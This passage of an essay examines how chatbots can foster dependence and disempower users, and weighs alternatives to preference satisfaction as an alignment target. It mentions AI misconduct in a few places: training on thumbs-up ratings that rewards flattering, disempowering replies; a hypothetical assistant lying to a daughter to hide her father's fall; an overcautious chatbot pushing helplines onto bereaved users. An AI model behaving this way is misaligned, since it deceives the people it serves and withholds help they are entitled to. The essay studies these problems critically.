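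Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because the study would miss anyone who regretted a message without telling Claude. That is plausible, but rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the model wrongly flagged signs of regret in one conversation in 10,000, that would account for 150 of the 270.

### Why approval is a poor guide

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had higher approval than average.

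Developers who train chatbots on people's immediate preferences face a problem. If users approve more often when Claude confirms their suspicions or writes their break-up messages, training on their ratings will produce more such replies, just as it can make a chatbot long-winded. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a developer who looked only at approval would think the chatbot was improving.

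The ratings don't prove that users preferred the disempowering replies, though. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone who wants reassurance may also be easier to please than someone who wants help fixing a program, although the pattern held within each subject area.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over. They generated 32 replies to each, then used the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have selected them more often as the batches grew, but their share hardly changed. So this reward model didn't push Claude towards taking over, as raw ratings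 might have, or away from it. The test was rough, since the model that judged which replies were disempowering sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best".

Sharma and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the high approval, which is that people may have a robust desire to defer. If people want to hand over some decisions, and would still want to after thinking it over, then a chatbot that takes those decisions isn't sacrificing their long-term interests to get a thumbs up. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, and the study doesn't count deference as harmful in itself.

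In the study, users who had acted against their values gave lower ratings than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones. This suggests that ratings reflect a harm only once the user has noticed it. But the study often identified the first group by their expressions of regret, so their low ratings are partly a result of how they were selected.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common over the year, even within the same subject areas. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models, but it was too gradual for the new models alone to explain. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

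### Loneliness and lost skills

Evidence on whether chatbots make people lonelier is mixed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships. In some studies, heavy users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less involved with other people. In others, chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, which would be about a million people out of 700 million.

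Surveys can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people talk more to chatbots, but randomised trials can, because researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot and how. Sharma and colleagues cite two such trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and report that neither found any discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it.

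A lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm. An average can also hide a small group of people who do badly. If only 0.15% of users become unusually attached, a trial with 1,000 participants would include one or two of them, far too few to show how the chatbot affected them. We would learn more from trials that recruited people who already relied heavily on chatbots.

Dependence can also weaken skills. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of getting help from AI. Whether such a loss matters depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but have GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on it. Talking to your own family is presumably one of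 these.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions to find out why people take personal troubles to a chatbot. A chatbot is always available, doesn't judge, and doesn't make people feel like a burden. Some people use chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, which might give someone the courage to talk to their sister or relieve them just enough that they never do.

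### Discovering your values for yourself

The argument of *Who's in Charge?* depends on its standard of authenticity. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are "something that each person must discover for themselves", so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering people, even if it means well. In their rating scheme, the ideal reply helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. They draw on Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy.

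This standard fits the users who said "it wasn't me". They felt alienated from what they had done, which is close to Christman's test for a lack of autonomy. A theorist of relational autonomy could accept that part and still object to the words "discover" and "for themselves".

Talk of discovering values implies that a person already has them. On Rousse's account, people form values by practising the skills of care. A widower may not know how close he wants to stay to his late wife's family until he has been through some awkward dinners with them. If a chatbot asks him to look inside himself for the answer, he may not have one yet. Chatbots can also shape people's views. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own minds. The chatbot may have distorted their views, but talking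 to a friend can have the same effect, so knowing that someone else helped to form a value is not enough to tell whether the influence was good or bad.

The words "for themselves" are a problem in cases like Vasanti's. Suppose a woman who thinks she has to put up with a violent husband asks a chatbot whether she is wrong to feel angry. If the chatbot only helps her clarify her values, it may repeat what the people around her taught her. A good friend would tell her that her husband has no right to hit her. Under the study's scheme, a chatbot that regularly gave her such verdicts would have the potential to distort her value judgements, even if every verdict was correct.

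Sharma and colleagues do say that safety should come before empowerment in a crisis, which would cover some of these cases. They also have good reason to worry about moral verdicts. In the conversations they studied, Claude called people's partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side. But the fault may be overconfidence about facts, which a chatbot could avoid without giving up every moral view. For example, it can say that hitting someone is wrong without claiming to know whether a user's partner did it.

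A third disagreement is over whether a person's circumstances matter. By the study's definition, even a prisoner is empowered if they see their situation clearly and respond to it in line with their values. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy more broadly, to include the opportunity and freedom to act on one's choices, which is closer to Oshana's view. For someone who relies on a chatbot, those opportunities partly depend on the company that runs it. Some heavy users in the study were distressed about message limits. If such a user loses access overnight, their beliefs and values stay the same, so by the study's standard they are no less empowered. Jang and colleagues would say that this lack of control over access is what makes the user dependent.

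The narrower standard is easier to apply because a transcript may reveal a user's false belief or regret, but seldom shows what choices the user has outside the conversation. It also avoids Khader's objection, since under it nobody counts as less autonomous merely for being poor or oppressed.

### What the companies ask of their models

Developers have to turn some view of dependence into a specification. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that the company uses in training. Anthropic published this version in January 2026, so the conversations from December don't show how well it works.

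Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term flourishing. They consider reliance acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

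The test of endorsement is close to Frankfurt's theory of autonomy. But the document also contains some views about what is good for people. It describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, encouraging genuine connection as a sign of real care, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. These views conflict when someone is content to talk only to Claude, and Claude then has to weigh them.

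OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a mixture of background values and "explicit, legible rules", with a process for changing them as the company learns from how people use its models. The paper argues that a readable document gives more people something concrete to question and improve. This implies a more public kind of autonomy, in which people have more control over a technology when they can find out how it is supposed to behave and object. That is valuable to someone who can't easily stop using a chatbot, although reading a rule doesn't give them the power to change it.

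Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to rules, partly because a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations would sometimes go against the person's interests. They also worry that training on such a rule could teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They accept that judgement makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. This unpredictability is hardest on people who rely on Claude every day, because they need to know whether they will get the same help tomorrow.

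### Messages after a funeral

Suppose Ruth's husband has died. His mother, her sister and two cousins write to her nearly every day. Ruth can't face answering, so each evening she pastes their messages into a chatbot, asks for replies and sends them unchanged. On the thirtieth evening, her mother-in-law asks to visit on Sunday. Ruth pastes this in with the rest and asks for a reply, without saying whether she wants the visit.

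*Who's in Charge?* would probably count this as at least moderate potential for action distortion, because Ruth regularly hands over messages that matter to her. That doesn't settle how the chatbot should respond. Here are clauses that a developer might write under three different standards:

| Standard | Clause in the specification | What the chatbot does on the thirtieth evening |
|---|---|---|
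| Satisfy the request | Write what the user asks for, in the style they want. Ask only for information you need to write it. | It asks whether the answer about Sunday is yes or no, and writes the replies. It will do the same on the hundredth evening. |
| Protect reflective endorsement | Help in ways the user endorses when they think about it. If they come to rely on you for something personal, ask whether they are happy with that, and act on the answer. | It asks about Sunday and writes the replies. Then it mentions that it has written all her messages for a month, and asks whether she wants to carry on like this. |
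| Sustain relationships and the user's power over the terms of help | Help the user keep up the relationships they want, on terms they set. Agree on what you will write, what they will write and when to reconsider. Let them change this at any time. | It asks about Sunday and writes the replies. It also offers to draft a note telling the family that she reads everything but can't answer much at the moment. It remembers whatever arrangement she chooses. |

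Under all three clauses, the chatbot writes Ruth's messages for her that evening. Making her try first would mean withholding help from a grieving woman for her own good, with very little evidence that she needs the practice.

The first clause is the least paternalistic in the usual sense, because the chatbot never interferes with Ruth for her own good. But it relies on her requests, which are poor evidence of what she wants. If she longs to talk to her family but can't bring herself to start, she is like the reluctant smoker, and her evening conversations with the chatbot feed a habit she would rather not have.

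A chatbot that just satisfies requests can also steer Ruth by accident. A less careful chatbot might skip the question about Sunday and write a gracious "not this week" because most of her earlier replies were like that. After eight such messages, her mother-in-law might stop offering to visit. Ruth would then have lost a visitor she might have wanted, even though nobody had overruled her.

The second clause gives her a chance to notice. One question a month is hardly interference, since she can answer "just write them" and the chatbot will. If it asked every evening, or wrote worse messages until she gave the right answer, it would be pressuring her.

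A small change in wording could make this clause much more paternalistic. It refers to what the user *endorses*, so the chatbot has to ask. If it referred to what she *would* endorse, as Anthropic's document does, the chatbot might try to predict her answer and decide that Ruth really wants to write her own messages. This is the corrective filter that Gabriel warned about. The prediction would also depend on when we imagine her reflecting. In a year, she might be grateful that the chatbot got her through the spring, or sorry that she never wrote to her husband's mother herself. Even if the chatbot knew which, it would still have to decide how much weight to give to how she feels tonight.

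Ruth might also endorse the arrangement for a bad reason. Perhaps she grew up believing that widows shouldn't trouble other people. The second clause gives no further guidance once she has said she is happy, but a friend might suggest that Ruth ask her sister whether she minds being troubled.

The third clause takes more account of the family. If Ruth tells them she can't answer much, they will expect less, and she may not need a script every evening. Like the "I'm not done" signal for people who stutter, the note changes what others do instead of requiring her to perform better. It also lets the family know how she is. Thirty fluent messages might persuade them that she is coping well, just when she needs someone to bring round a meal. Noddings thought that caring is complete only when the other person receives it, and at present most of the family's care reaches the chatbot instead of Ruth.

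This clause could also become the most paternalistic of the three. If a developer shortened it to "sustain the user's relationships", the chatbot would have an aim for Ruth that she might not share. Her mother-in-law may blame her for the death, and Ruth may use the scripts to keep a cruel woman at a distance. A chatbot trained to increase contact with relatives would then push her towards someone who hurts her. So the clause has to cover only relationships she wants, and put her terms ahead of keeping in touch. Even negotiating terms takes effort she may not have, so by default the chatbot should just write the messages.

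Even with those restrictions, the third clause differs from the second when Ruth is happy with the arrangement but has no control over it. Suppose the company suddenly halves the number of messages she can send, or replaces the model with one that keeps recommending counselling. The day before, she would have said she was content, so the second clause would not have required any change. Under the third, the company should already have promised her notice of such changes and a way to keep the arrangement she chose.

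All three clauses need an exception for emergencies. If Ruth wrote that she wanted to die, the chatbot should respond to that before discussing Sunday. Most people would accept this much paternalism. But grief makes people vulnerable, and a cautious developer might easily extend the exception to every bereaved user. Ruth would then get a helpline number even when she asked for help thanking a cousin for flowers.

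### Care as a utility function

A developer could also try to express these aims as numbers. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, do this for a chatbot that is meant to give support without creating dependency. They score each possible reply by

*U* = 1.00 × autonomy support − 1.00 × dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness,

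where each quality has a score from 1 to 5. This function doesn't represent the user's preferences. It represents what the designers think a good reply is like, so a chatbot can maximise it without assuming that the user maximises anything.

The system starts with a description of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. A small neural network uses this to estimate how vulnerable the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Manir and Oates call this estimate a care signal, and compare it loosely to the chemicals that adjust how strongly circuits in the brain respond. The language model then writes five replies. Four use fixed settings, and the fifth is less random the more vulnerable the user seems. Four more networks score the replies for the qualities in the formula, and the system sends the reply with the highest utility.

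They built the system on a small language model and used 2,000 invented dialogues, which they generated from templates. These cover six kinds of situation, such as users who keep asking for reassurance and chatbots that become overprotective. On 200 dialogues that they had kept out of training, the average scores were:

| System | Utility | Dependency risk | Coercion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.16 | 2.33 | 2.05 |
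| Only the reply that uses the care signal | −0.15 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 0.34 | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| Best of the five replies | 0.41 | 2.30 | 1.89 |

Picking the best of five replies raised utility by 0.25 over ordinary fine-tuning. About four-fifths of this gain came from lower coercion scores (1.25 × 0.16 = 0.20), and only a tenth came from lower dependency. The dependency score fell by less than 0.03 points, a very small effect for a system meant to avoid dependency, and training on preferences reduced it just as much.

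The improvement in utility is also partly circular, because the same networks chose and scored the replies. The care signal alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Manir and Oates argue that it still helps by adding a different kind of reply to the batch, and report that utility fell to 0.03 without it. That result is odd, because the remaining replies included one written with the baseline settings, and picking the best of a batch shouldn't normally do worse than the baseline reply.

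There is little evidence from outside the system. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14 of them. Choosing by coin toss would favor the new system at least that often 27% of the time. The researchers also tried ten real conversations about emotional problems, but only with the ordinary fine-tuned model.

The formula could still be useful if its weights were right. Suppose the chatbot has two possible replies to Ruth, and the networks score them like this:

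| Reply | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmly writes all the messages | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Briskly tells her to write what she feels | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.45 |

The brisk reply wins easily because reducing dependency by one point is worth almost three points of supportiveness. Ruth would get her messages only if the weight on supportiveness rose above 1, nearly three times its current value. Whoever sets that weight decides how paternalistic the chatbot will be. Manir and Oates set it by hand and suggest that future systems could learn the weights from people's preferences or from long-term outcomes. Learning them from immediate preferences would bring back the problem with thumbs-up ratings.

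The formula also scores only the reply. It doesn't account for whether Ruth's mother-in-law comes on Sunday or whether Ruth can change the arrangement. Ruth comes closest to setting her own terms in the boundaries section of the user description, where she could write "Do the messages and don't coach me". One of the six kinds of test dialogue checks whether the chatbot respects boundaries like this. But respecting a boundary only affects a reply's scores. Unless the designers first rule out replies that break it, other qualities can outweigh it, just as a good enough job could outweigh the daughter's promise.

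## What could replace preference satisfaction as the target of alignment?

Ruth's chatbot serves only Ruth. When family members share an assistant, they may want different things, and telling it to satisfy the user no longer settles what it should do.

Suppose Arthur, who is 84, wants to keep living alone. His daughter Helen looks after him every evening after work, and she is worn out. They share an AI assistant, which reminds him to take his pills, orders his shopping and arranges her visits. On Tuesday Arthur falls in the kitchen. He isn't hurt, and he asks the assistant not to tell Helen. That night Helen asks the assistant how his day went and whether he should move into a care home.

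### Adding up what Arthur and Helen want

The usual way to satisfy several people's preferences is to add up their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject this approach, set out the main argument for it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that Arthur, Helen and the assistant all satisfy the four axioms, and that the assistant prefers one option to another whenever both of them do. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

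*U*(assistant) = *w*₁ × *U*(Arthur) + *w*₂ × *U*(Helen).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of the two they would be should consider each equally likely.

| Option | Arthur | Helen | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay at home with a paid carer | 6 | 6 | 12 |
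| Move to a care home | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The paid carer wins. But Helen's numbers would represent her preferences just as well if we doubled them, and the care home would then win by 20 to 18. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, but Arthur probably thinks another fall is much less likely than Helen does.

The numbers also depend on which preferences we ask about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what would be best all things considered. For her own sake, Helen may want Arthur to move, but all things considered she may want him to stay where he is happy. People disagree about whether to count the second kind. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) examines a rule called sovereignty, under which other people's preferences don't count when a choice affects only one person's outcome.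 Under this rule, Helen would have no say in what Arthur eats for breakfast. The rule doesn't settle whether to count her preferences about where he lives, because that affects her evenings too.

If the assistant learned from immediate approval, it might hide the fall from Helen by telling her that nothing had happened. Arthur would keep his secret, Helen would go to bed reassured, and both might give the assistant a thumbs up.

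### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its role. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards, and developers would train it on human judgements of how well it met them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard.

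They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, help people through hard choices without deciding for them, let their values change without manipulating them, and respect people other than its user. Such an assistant could give Arthur good advice about care homes. But they concede that it is "far less obvious" what it means to assist several people whose values conflict. For those cases, they want standards that one could justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Arthur and Helen might agree, for instance, that the assistant will report any fall that needs a doctor and keep quiet about the rest. It then wouldn't tell Helen about Tuesday's fall, but she would know that Arthur may have fallen even when it reports nothing.

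If they have never discussed it, the assistant could try to work out what they would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people who can't agree can each have their own system, as long as this places little burden on others. Separate systems would settle an argument over what music to play, but not this one, because Helen would still have to look after Arthur every evening.

It is also unclear which role the assistant has. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes a chatbot that refuses to discuss a lonely user's personal life, which would seem badly wrong from a mental health app but reasonable from a maths tutor. Arthur's assistant helps to care for him, takes instructions from both him and Helen, and may be a service she pays for. Earp and colleagues point out that the company behind a chatbot also shapes the relationship. If the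 company treats whoever pays as the customer, Helen could end up monitoring her father through something he thinks of as his own.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which record why something matters to people as well as what they choose. The paper argues that written principles have too little structure. An assistant told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving answers, and the principle doesn't determine which. Thick models would restrict the form of a value but not its content, much as grammar restricts sentences. For example, a developer might accept only values that someone considers part of living well, or only those that improve on an earlier value by addressing something it missed.

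Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a procedure of this kind, called Moral Graph Elicitation:

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should answer a difficult question, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer.
2. It leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else, and writes the rest on a "values card", which the person can edit.
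3. A language model writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser.
4. If most of them say yes, an arrow joins the first value to the second for that type of situation.
5. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking items in a network, finds the values that the arrows tend to lead to.

PageRank lets votes build on each other. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first vote also helps D. This may stop a majority from overriding people who know more. One question in the trial came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A card called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

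The trial involved 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it was fair, whether or not their own value ranked first.

An interview might show that Arthur cares most about deciding when he gets up and who comes into his house, while Helen looks for signs that she can stop worrying. The assistant could then suggest that he wear a fall alarm if she stops asking about his day. But Arthur may want to stay because he lived in that house with his wife, and perhaps no plan would both keep him there and give Helen her evenings back. About 4% of the time, Klingefjord and colleagues can't reconcile a conflict, so they leave it out and let the model use its discretion. They also say their approach isn't well suited to situations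 where one side can only win if the other loses.

Developers could at least find out how much discretion the model has. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes judging each pair of replies by one principle at a time. If "respect Arthur's decisions" favours one reply and "prevent injuries" favours the other, the model has to decide which principle matters more.

### Requirements that override preferences

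Kazeev and Phan think that negotiating over values is the wrong remedy. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), they argue that even coherent, widely shared preferences can do great harm. About 30% of adults worldwide, for example, believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. They propose four requirements that no preference can override, and suggest a way to check each one:

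| Requirement | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results, such as whether patients recover |
| Accuracy | Forecasting scores and tests of whether confidence matches success |
| Honesty | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities, even when someone rewords the question |
| Lawfulness | Measures of how predictably and impersonally institutions apply their rules |

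The last check measures institutions, so developers would still need a test for the assistant itself.

Developers would train a system to meet these requirements first, and only then adapt it to different users. They would publish each version of the requirements with reasons, so that the people affected could challenge it. Competence is the objective, and the other three requirements limit how the system may pursue it. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit rather than one more term to add up, because a system that aimed only at good results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate the risk of another fall to get Arthur into a care home for his own good.

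The honesty requirement rules out telling Helen that nothing happened. The assistant could say that Arthur has asked it to keep the details of his day private. But if it said this only on days when he fell, she would soon work out what it meant, so it would have to say the same thing every night.

It is harder to say what competence requires. Kazeev and Phan judge a result by the user's goal, but Arthur and Helen have different goals. When people legitimately disagree about goals, Kazeev and Phan want the system to present the range of reasonable views. They treat a culture's reliance on family in old age as a legitimate difference, so the assistant would explain the options and leave open where Arthur should live.

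### The relationship as the unit of evaluation

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) object that preference training evaluates one reply at a time, although people become attached to a chatbot over months. Their framework, Relate, is mainly about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, but it also gives companies obligations to users. It sorts systems into four tiers: simple tools, systems that adapt to the user, systems to which users form emotional ties, and companions built for a deep bond.

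Before releasing a system, its developer would fill in a Relational Impact Assessment, describing any features that encourage attachment, such as a lasting memory and a consistent personality, and judging whether users are likely to be vulnerable. The developer's obligations would depend on the system's tier. In the highest tier, the developer would have to tell users that it designed the system to create attachment, and prepare them for any change to the system's personality.

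Pasandi and Pasandi fill in a sample assessment for Replika, a companion chatbot. In February 2023, Replika's makers removed its romantic features without warning, and the share of posts about mental health on a users' forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Under Relate, the company would have had to give notice. But Pasandi and Pasandi wrote the sample with hindsight, so it doesn't show that developers would spot such problems in advance.

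If the assistant chats with Arthur every day and remembers his stories, it probably belongs in the third tier for him, but only in the second for Helen, who mostly uses it to arrange visits. An assessment might reveal that Arthur feels able to live alone because the assistant keeps him company, which the other procedures could miss. If so, his preference partly depends on a product that its maker could change at any time. But Relate has no method for weighing his wishes against Helen's, because it evaluates relationships between people and machines. Pasandi and Pasandi present it as a complement to alignment, so developers would still need something else to train the assistant on.

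### Where the verdicts differ

| Target | What does Helen hear about the fall? | Where should Arthur live? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Whatever scores highest, possibly a lie | At home with a paid carer, on the first set of numbers |
| Role norms | Whatever she and Arthur agreed she would hear | They decide, with help |
| Thick values | Depends on which value people judge wisest in such cases | Wherever suits what both care about, if such a place exists |
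| Fixed requirements | No lie, but perhaps no details | Left open |
| Relate | No verdict | No verdict |

Relate leaves the whole conflict unresolved. The fixed requirements settle what the assistant may say but not where Arthur should live. Role norms and thick values may answer both questions, but only if Arthur and Helen can reach an agreement or find a value that covers what each cares about.

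Preference satisfaction always gives an answer, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, since doubling Helen's numbers was enough to change the answer to sending Arthur to a care home.

### Who negotiates, and who does the caring?

An agreement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Suppose Helen spends 30 hours a week looking after Arthur and would never abandon him. Any deal that cuts this to 28 hours makes her better off, so she may accept it even if her brother does nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss theories on which mutual benefit is enough if the bargaining starts from a fair position, but they favour a more demanding idea of fairness. Helen could reasonably reject a norm that gives her all the work because she is the daughter.

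She may not want to reject it. *Constructive Alignment* draws on feminist and critical race scholars who hold that power relations shape people's preferences about work, care and standing up for themselves. If Arthur, Helen and her brother all believe that care is a daughter's job, they will easily agree on it, and the assistant will ring Helen whenever a paid carer cancels. Kazeev and Phan similarly object to negotiated norms because the negotiators may write their own harmful values into the agreement. But their requirements wouldn't help Helen much, because an assistant can be accurate, honest and lawful and still ring her every time.

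An interview might do better if it showed that Helen mostly worries about what her relatives will think. If she sincerely considers looking after her father part of living well, that would go on her card, and perhaps it should. The interview can't show whether she would feel the same if her family had expected as much of her brother. Developers could at least test the assistant's own assumptions by changing "daughter" to "son" in otherwise identical requests and checking whether it calls a different person.

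An agreement to keep Arthur's falls private could also become dangerous if his memory is much worse in a year. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any specification of values becomes inadequate for a highly autonomous system once people stop revising it, partly because using AI changes what the words in the specification mean. Developers might write rules in which "consent" means explicit approval, but Arthur may later approve of things only because he has come to trust a friendly assistant.

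Spizzirri also argues that keeping several values separate only postpones weighing them, since the system eventually has to act. This is a fair objection to thick values and role norms, because Helen wants an answer tonight, but a developer can choose a safe default for tonight without claiming that it is the permanently correct balance. Revision also carries a risk, since Arthur's later wishes may partly reflect the assistant's influence.

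### Can an interview measure a value?

Klingefjord and colleagues' trial is better evidence that people like the procedure than that it measures their values. The language model GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, and the researchers told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. A further trial could test this by showing other participants equally persuasive stories about the opposite change. The researchers acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases.

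The researchers also tested whether values apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are vague enough to suit almost any question, which would be a problem for a method meant to give specific guidance. The software had also picked cards that resembled each participant's own value, so a good fit isn't surprising.

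A more direct test of reliability would be to interview the same people a month later with a different language model and compare the cards. Even then, similar cards might only show that people had learned how to describe themselves to a chatbot.

### The case for the simpler target

The liberal argument for preference satisfaction is that it limits what designers can impose on users. A designer who values safety above everything can't use the assistant to move Arthur into a care home if it has to do what Arthur wants. Every alternative gives someone more room to overrule him, whether by negotiating a norm, deciding which of his statements count as values, or defining a good result. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open who, if anyone, has the standing to define flourishing, and when an AI may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term good.

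This argument is strong when a choice affects one person, but weaker when people's preferences conflict. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which discusses John Rawls's political liberalism, gives the example of a state choosing between a nature reserve and a golf course. If one person wants the reserve as strongly as another wants the golf course, the state still has to decide whose desire matters more, so it can't be neutral. Whoever sets the weights for Arthur and Helen can't be neutral either. Designers also influence the result through the options they list, for example by leaving out the paid carer.

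The engineering argument is that developers can train a system to raise a single score, compare versions and notice when one gets worse. Thanks to RLHF, preferences also have a much longer record on real models. The alternatives have had far less testing:

- **Role norms:** The closest approach in use is probably collective constitutional AI, in which members of the public propose and vote on principles for a model. It has produced some that are too vague to guide anyone, such as "The AI should be fun".
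- **Thick values:** Klingefjord and colleagues left training to future work. They demonstrated their graph in a conversation between one of the researchers and a version of GPT-4 that picked suitable cards for each reply. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical".
- **Fixed requirements:** Developers already train for accuracy and honesty, but Kazeev and Phan's article makes a case for the whole package and doesn't test it on a model.
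- **Relate:** Pasandi and Pasandi say that reliable tools for assigning systems to tiers don't exist yet.

Anyone can check whether a single score went up, but it is much harder to find out why. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that nobody can easily trace how one annotator's comparison affected a model's reply, whereas a values card can be traced back to the person who wrote it.

A score can also hide how little people prefer one thing to another. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports a workshop in which residents made 2,100 comparisons between AI-generated images of public spaces. They preferred the images from a model trained on people's preferences 700 times, those from the original model 300 times, and neither 1,100 times. A developer could truthfully report that people preferred the trained model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, or in only a third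 of all comparisons. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike or lacked the context people needed to judge them. The paper recommends treating a high rate of neutral answers as a reason to review the question or consult people in another way. A developer could keep the single score and still do this by publishing the neutral answers alongside it.
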